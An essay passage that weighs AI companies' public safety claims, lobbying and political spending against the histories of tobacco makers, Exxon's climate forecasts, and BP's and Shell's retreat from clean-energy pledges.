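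ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so someone judging the AI companies in late 2026 is in about the same position as someone judging the cigarette makers in 1958, four years after the Frank Statement. A careful investigator then would have found reassuring advertisements and hardly any internal memos.

The absence of damning AI documents is therefore weak evidence of innocence. Suppose a company that is deceiving the public has a 10 percent chance of being exposed by leaked or released documents in its first few years. Then no such documents would appear in that time for 90 percent of deceptive companies and all honest ones. Someone who first thought a company was 50 percent likely to be deceiving the public, and then saw no such documents, should lower that probability only to about 47 percent.

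Secrets probably leak faster from AI companies than they did from cigarette makers. Researchers resign and publish their reasons, staff sign open letters, and an angry memo by Anthropic's chief executive reached the press within about a week. If the chance of exposure is 40 percent instead of 10, the same person's estimate that a company is hiding misconduct falls to about 38 percent when none has come out. That is a bigger change, but still far from clearing the company, and the higher chance of exposure applies least to classified military work.

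### Where the comparison fails

Cigarettes harm people who use them as intended. No way of smoking them is safe, so a tobacco company's whole business depends on that harm. Most uses of an AI model, such as writing software or translating a letter, harm nobody. An AI company that refuses to supply fully autonomous weapons is ruling out one use of a general product. The nearest tobacco equivalent would be a company that refused to supply cigarettes for soldiers' rations but went on selling them in every shop. Either refusal is not much evidence about the company's main business, though an AI company's main business isn't harmful in the way selling cigarettes is.

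The military also differs from smokers as a customer. Cigarette makers deceived millions of people who couldn't test the product themselves and were often addicted. The Pentagon has its own testers and lawyers, and it wanted fewer restrictions, so its dispute with Anthropic was about permitted uses, not hidden dangers. The tobacco test applies better to what AI companies tell the public about their military work than to what they tell the military.

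The tobacco comparison also tests honesty, and an honest seller can still do great harm. Liggett stopped deceiving smokers when it confessed, but its cigarettes still caused cancer. An AI company's candor about extreme risks may even make its conduct look worse, because someone who knowingly takes a grave risk is usually more to blame than someone who doesn't see it. The companies reply that careful developers should build the technology before careless ones do. That excuse depends on how much more careful they are, which their warnings can't show.

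Warnings mostly help people who can act on them. A smoker who reads that cigarettes are addictive can try to quit, but a nonsmoker in the same room breathes the smoke regardless of the warning. People who live where an army uses AI to choose targets are in the nonsmoker's position, however frankly the developer describes its model's errors.

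## Compare with oil companies

Oil companies are a better model than cigarette makers for comparing AI companies with one another. The cigarette makers all took the same position for four decades, but some oil companies broke with the others over climate change in the 1990s, and their records since then show how much the break affected their conduct. Oil also resembles AI in that most customers find it useful, while much of the harm falls on other people.

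### How good Exxon's forecasts were

In 2015, journalists uncovered internal memos showing that Exxon's scientists had warned its executives about global warming since at least 1977. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested how accurate the company's forecasts had been. The paper examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers, which contained 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of them, usually with academics, and took the other four from outside research.

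The simpler of their two tests compares the predicted warming per decade with the warming that followed, up to 2019. A projection passes if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference includes zero. But a good climate model can fail this test if its users guessed wrongly how much carbon dioxide people would emit. The adjusted test therefore divides the warming (ΔT) by the change in the energy that human activity traps (ΔF, in watts per square meter). It then scales the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide, which traps about 3.7 watts more:

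implied response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Ten of the 16 projections passed the simple test and 12 passed the adjusted one. Some were high and low versions of the same forecast, so the projections can also be grouped by graph or table. If each graph or table is counted once, 10 of 12 passed the simple test and 9 of 12 passed the adjusted one. Depending on the method, 63 to 83 percent were accurate. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 projections by academic and government scientists.

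Each projection also got a skill score, which compares its error with that of a forecast of no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent and the no-warming forecast scores zero. If the world warms by 0.18°C a decade, a model that predicted 0.20°C has about a ninth of the no-warming forecast's error, so it scores about 89 percent. Exxon's projections averaged 67 percent, and the independent ones averaged 69 percent.

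The company's leaders publicly dismissed such forecasts. Chief executive Lee Raymond said in 1999 that they rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. An Exxon projection from 1982 had put the difference in warming at 1.3°C. The company's scientists had estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, and the UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that it had been detected. In 2004, the company still said that scientific uncertainties limited its ability to determine the human role in climate change.

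ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. The Los Angeles Times' *Exxon Mobil publicly denied global warming for years but quietly predicted it* (2023) quotes company spokesperson Todd Spitler: "those who suggest 'we knew' are wrong". He said that critics had recast well-intended internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign. According to Scientific American, he also told reporters that the company's climate research had led to nearly 150 papers, including more than 50 peer-reviewed ones that it made public.

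The reply has some merit. Five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers, so Exxon hid less of its science than the cigarette makers did. Nobody in 1982 could know that a forecast would still look accurate 40 years later. Supran and Oreskes have also given expert help in some lawsuits against oil companies. But Exxon's scientists put the uncertainty in their projections at about 21 percent, small enough to rule out the possibility of no warming, while its executives told the public that the science couldn't establish whether people were warming the planet.

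Exxon's record is a reason to check whether AI companies' executives and lobbyists contradict the research on dangers that their own companies publish.

### BP and Shell break ranks

The National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to fight binding limits on carbon emissions. Its members included oil, coal, power, chemical and car companies. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) found that the coalition relied on three arguments: the science was uncertain, limits would hurt the economy, and the United States should not act without developing countries. In December 1995, the coalition's scientists told it that almost all of the skeptics' scientific arguments were false, but it kept claiming that the science was too uncertain to justify binding limits.

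BP left the Global Climate Coalition in October 1996, according to Brulle, though edie's *The stage is set for US to resume leadership* dates BP's departure to 1997 and Shell's to 1998. BP's chairman explained that the company could no longer discount a possible link between greenhouse gases and climate change. Exxon, an early member according to DeSmog's *Global Climate Coalition (GCC)*, stayed. Most of the other large oil companies left over the following years, and from March 2000 the coalition admitted only trade associations.

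If anything, BP saved money by leaving, since the coalition charged its members dues. But BP deserves more credit than the companies that left later, because in 1996 the coalition still had a treaty to fight. One coalition official recalled that after the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, many American companies lost interest because they thought the Senate would never ratify it.

A company could also leave the coalition and still support the campaign indirectly. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, was a member and had represented all the major oil companies in the coalition from the start. A company that resigned but kept paying the institute was still helping to fund a coalition member. The same issue arises with AI companies that support regulation but belong to trade associations that oppose it.

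### What became of BP's target

In August 2020, BP announced that it would produce 40% less oil and gas by 2030 (Offshore, *BP targeting 40% lower oil and gas production by 2030*, 2020). None of the other three largest private oil companies had made such a promise. BP later revised the target twice. S&P Global's *BP to spend up to $16 bil more by 2030* (2023) called the first revision "a major backtrack", and BP announced the second in *Growing shareholder value* (2025).

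| Date | Planned oil and gas output in 2030 | Planned investment in cleaner energy |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | About 1.5 million barrels a day, 40% below 2019 | About $5 billion a year within a decade, ten times the earlier level |
| February 2023 | 25% below 2019 | Up to $8 billion more by 2030 for BP's "transition" businesses, and as much again for oil and gas |
| February 2025 | 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day | $1.5 to $2 billion a year, over $5 billion less than previously planned |

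The 2020 figures imply that BP produced about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2019, so the 2025 plan would return production to near that level. In a footnote to that plan, BP retired every aim it had first announced on August 4, 2020.

BP did keep a narrower promise to cut emissions from its own operations by 20 percent by 2025. By early that year, it had cut them by about 38 percent from 2019 levels. But that figure leaves out the emissions from customers burning its oil and gas, which only the production target would have affected.

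Norman (2026), in *BP braces for hit of up to $4.5bn*, reported in October that the company expected to write down up to $4.5bn after turning away from green energy. Morningstar's *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026) adds that Meg O'Neill, who became chief executive in April, would update the strategy in December, and that pressure on BP had grown when Elliott Management, an activist hedge fund, took a stake in February 2025. Whatever BP's leaders believed in 2020, they could not commit later managers or shareholders to it.

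### Words, pledges and money at four oil companies

One company's reversal could be bad luck, so it helps to compare several companies over a longer period. *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* (Li, Trencher and Asuka, 2022) compares the four companies from 2009 to 2020. It counts 39 keywords, such as "renewable" and "net zero", in annual reports to measure what the companies said. It scores each company every year on 25 indicators, 14 for pledges and disclosures and 11 for concrete actions. A company gets +1 for a step towards clean energy, −1 for a step that contradicts it, and 0 if there is no evidence either way. The paper also tracks investment, earnings, production, reserves and sales.

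| Measure | BP | Shell | Chevron | ExxonMobil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate and clean-energy words | Sharp rise, especially in 2019 | Steady rise | Little change | Some rise, but mostly based on summary reports |
| Pledge to reach net-zero emissions by 2050 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Score for concrete actions | Above the American companies | Above the American companies | Zero or below every year | Zero or below every year |
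| Share of capital spending on clean energy, 2010 to late 2018 | Over 2% | 1.33% | About 0.2% | About 0.2% |
| Oil and gas production | No lasting fall | No lasting fall | No lasting fall | Fell after 2011 |

BP and Shell did better than the two American companies on most measures. BP's share of spending on clean energy was about ten times ExxonMobil's, but it was still only a little over 2 percent. BP's worldwide renewable power capacity equaled that of about two large gas-fired power plants.

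Judging by production alone would put ExxonMobil first, because its output fell from about 4.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 3.8 million in 2020. But Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the market, not to any climate policy. Judging companies by results can therefore be as misleading as judging them by what they say, unless we check what caused the results.

Some promises failed within a year or two. Shell pledged to invest $1 billion to $2 billion a year in renewables from 2018 to 2020, but published a figure only for 2020, when it spent $0.9 billion. BP said in its 2019 annual report that it would shift investment away from oil and gas. In the same year it added 58,000 square kilometers to the area where it could explore for them.

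The companies' lobbying also often contradicted their statements. ExxonMobil had supported carbon pricing, which makes polluters pay for their emissions, since at least 2009, but Li and colleagues cite reports that all four companies lobbied to block or weaken it. Li and colleagues conclude that all four were rightly accused of greenwashing, or claiming to be greener than they were.

The study can't show that BP's and Shell's leaders were more ethical. It suggests that stricter climate policies in Europe may partly explain why the European companies did more. If so, another London-based company in BP's place might have made much the same pledges, and another Texas-based company in ExxonMobil's place might also have refused to.

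### How long to wait before judging

The oil companies' history suggests judging a company by its statements, lobbying and investments together, repeatedly over about a decade. In the autumn of 2020, BP had a detailed plan that its competitors lacked. It weakened the plan's production target after 30 months and abandoned it after less than five years. Google also reversed its promise on weapons, though it kept that promise for longer than BP kept its target. Anthropic's refusal is nine months old and won't reach 30 months until August 2028.

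Customers, employees and legislators can't wait ten years to judge a company. They can give it provisional credit and name in advance the events that would change their minds. For BP in 2020, the useful questions were how much it would spend on new oil and gas fields and whether future managers would keep the target. For an AI company that calls for regulation, the equivalent question is whether it supports a bill that would bind it and has a real chance of passing.

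### What AI companies want from legislators

AI executives now call for restraint more openly than oil executives have. Amodei called for a slowdown of frontier AI in September 2026, and Axios reported that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, had backed the call. The Next Web reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on November 30 that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

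The same companies disagreed about SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. It got many of them and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

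A milder California bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 and requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI asked the governor to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead. In spring 2025, OpenAI and Google had urged the White House to override state AI laws with federal rules. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on such laws, Amodei argued against it in The New York Times.

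Altman's position has moved back and forth, so anyone judging OpenAI's politics by it would have reached a different answer depending on when they looked. In May 2023 he told the Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. His November 2026 proposal is closer to his first position, though it relies on agreement among the companies.

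Companies also express their positions through political spending, which costs them more than testimony. A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, favors a single national framework over state AI laws. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Brockman as a private individual. In February 2026, two weeks before it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees, which back state candidates friendly to the industry.

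Brockman's donation is in tension with his proposal of November 30, though someone can consistently want developers to agree on limits and oppose 50 sets of state rules. OpenAI is not responsible for everything its president does with his own money, but few people would ignore a donation of that size from an oil company's president when judging the company's climate policy.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
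|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for restraint in autumn 2026 | Amodei made the September call | Altman backed it and later proposed limits | Hassabis backed it | Not among the backers Axios named |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Cautious support after amendments | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | Asked for other ways to comply | No known endorsement before it passed | No known endorsement before it passed |
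| Federal override of state AI laws | Opposed the ten-year ban, but drafted a narrower override in 2026 | Asked for it | Asked for it | Backs state candidates opposed to strict AI rules |
| Election spending | $20 million to a group favoring safeguards | Its president funds the other side | No large committee of its own known | Tens of millions through its own committees |

Anthropic has the best record of the four companies if one thinks AI needs more binding rules. A reader who thinks such rules would do more harm than good could reverse the ranking, or at least use the table only to judge whether each company's actions match its public statements. On that measure, Anthropic's record on bills and donations is more consistent than OpenAI's. Meta is fairly consistent too, since it has lobbied and spent against strict rules without making a comparable call for them.

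### The draft bill that Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators of AI models would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part.

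This is the kind of evidence that took decades to emerge about oil companies, and it counts somewhat against Anthropic. The company had publicly fought a ban on state AI laws but was privately proposing to override some of them. The power to block a model might also rarely have been usable, because a court would find it hard to call a risk imminent before the model had done any damage. Anthropic's reported answer addressed the state laws but not these other objections.

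A more favorable reading is that anyone who wants Congress to pass a law has to offer something its majority might accept, and a weak federal law may be better than none. The draft would still have created binding duties, whereas the Global Climate Coalition fought every binding limit on emissions.

In November, Amodei publicly proposed stronger rules, including mandatory outside testing and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from new competitors. That charge is hard to dismiss, because Anthropic can afford compliance costs that a start-up can't. But the plan would also delay Anthropic's own strongest models. The revised bill should show whether Anthropic is asking Congress for the same rules in private.

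### Where the comparison holds

AI companies resemble oil companies most in how they justify their main business. ExxonMobil argued in 2020 that if one company cut its output, production would shift to another. Anthropic now makes a pause in development depend partly on what its competitors do, and Google and OpenAI can say that the Pentagon would have bought models from another company. BP and Shell talked about an energy transition while continuing to look for oil, and every frontier developer that warns about powerful AI is still building more powerful models. In both industries, the more careful companies differ from the others more in their words and policies than in their main products.

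The clearest difference is that AI companies are divided in politics as well as in public relations. BP left the Global Climate Coalition but didn't fund a rival campaign for binding limits on the same scale. Anthropic has funded such a campaign, and some of its competitors' leaders are funding the opposing side. The leading AI developers have also spoken more frankly about the dangers of their technology than Exxon's chief executives did.

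AI companies can't yet be scored on investment, the measure that exposed the oil companies, because no frontier developer regularly publishes what share of its spending or computing power goes to safety in a form that outsiders can compare from year to year. The one well-known pledge came from OpenAI, which in 2023 promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling far more capable AI. It dissolved the team responsible within a year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

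American lobbying disclosures show how much a company spends and which bills it discusses with officials, but not which side it takes. The share of each company's revenue from the military is also unknown, so nobody can tell whether its defense work is growing faster than its limits on that work.
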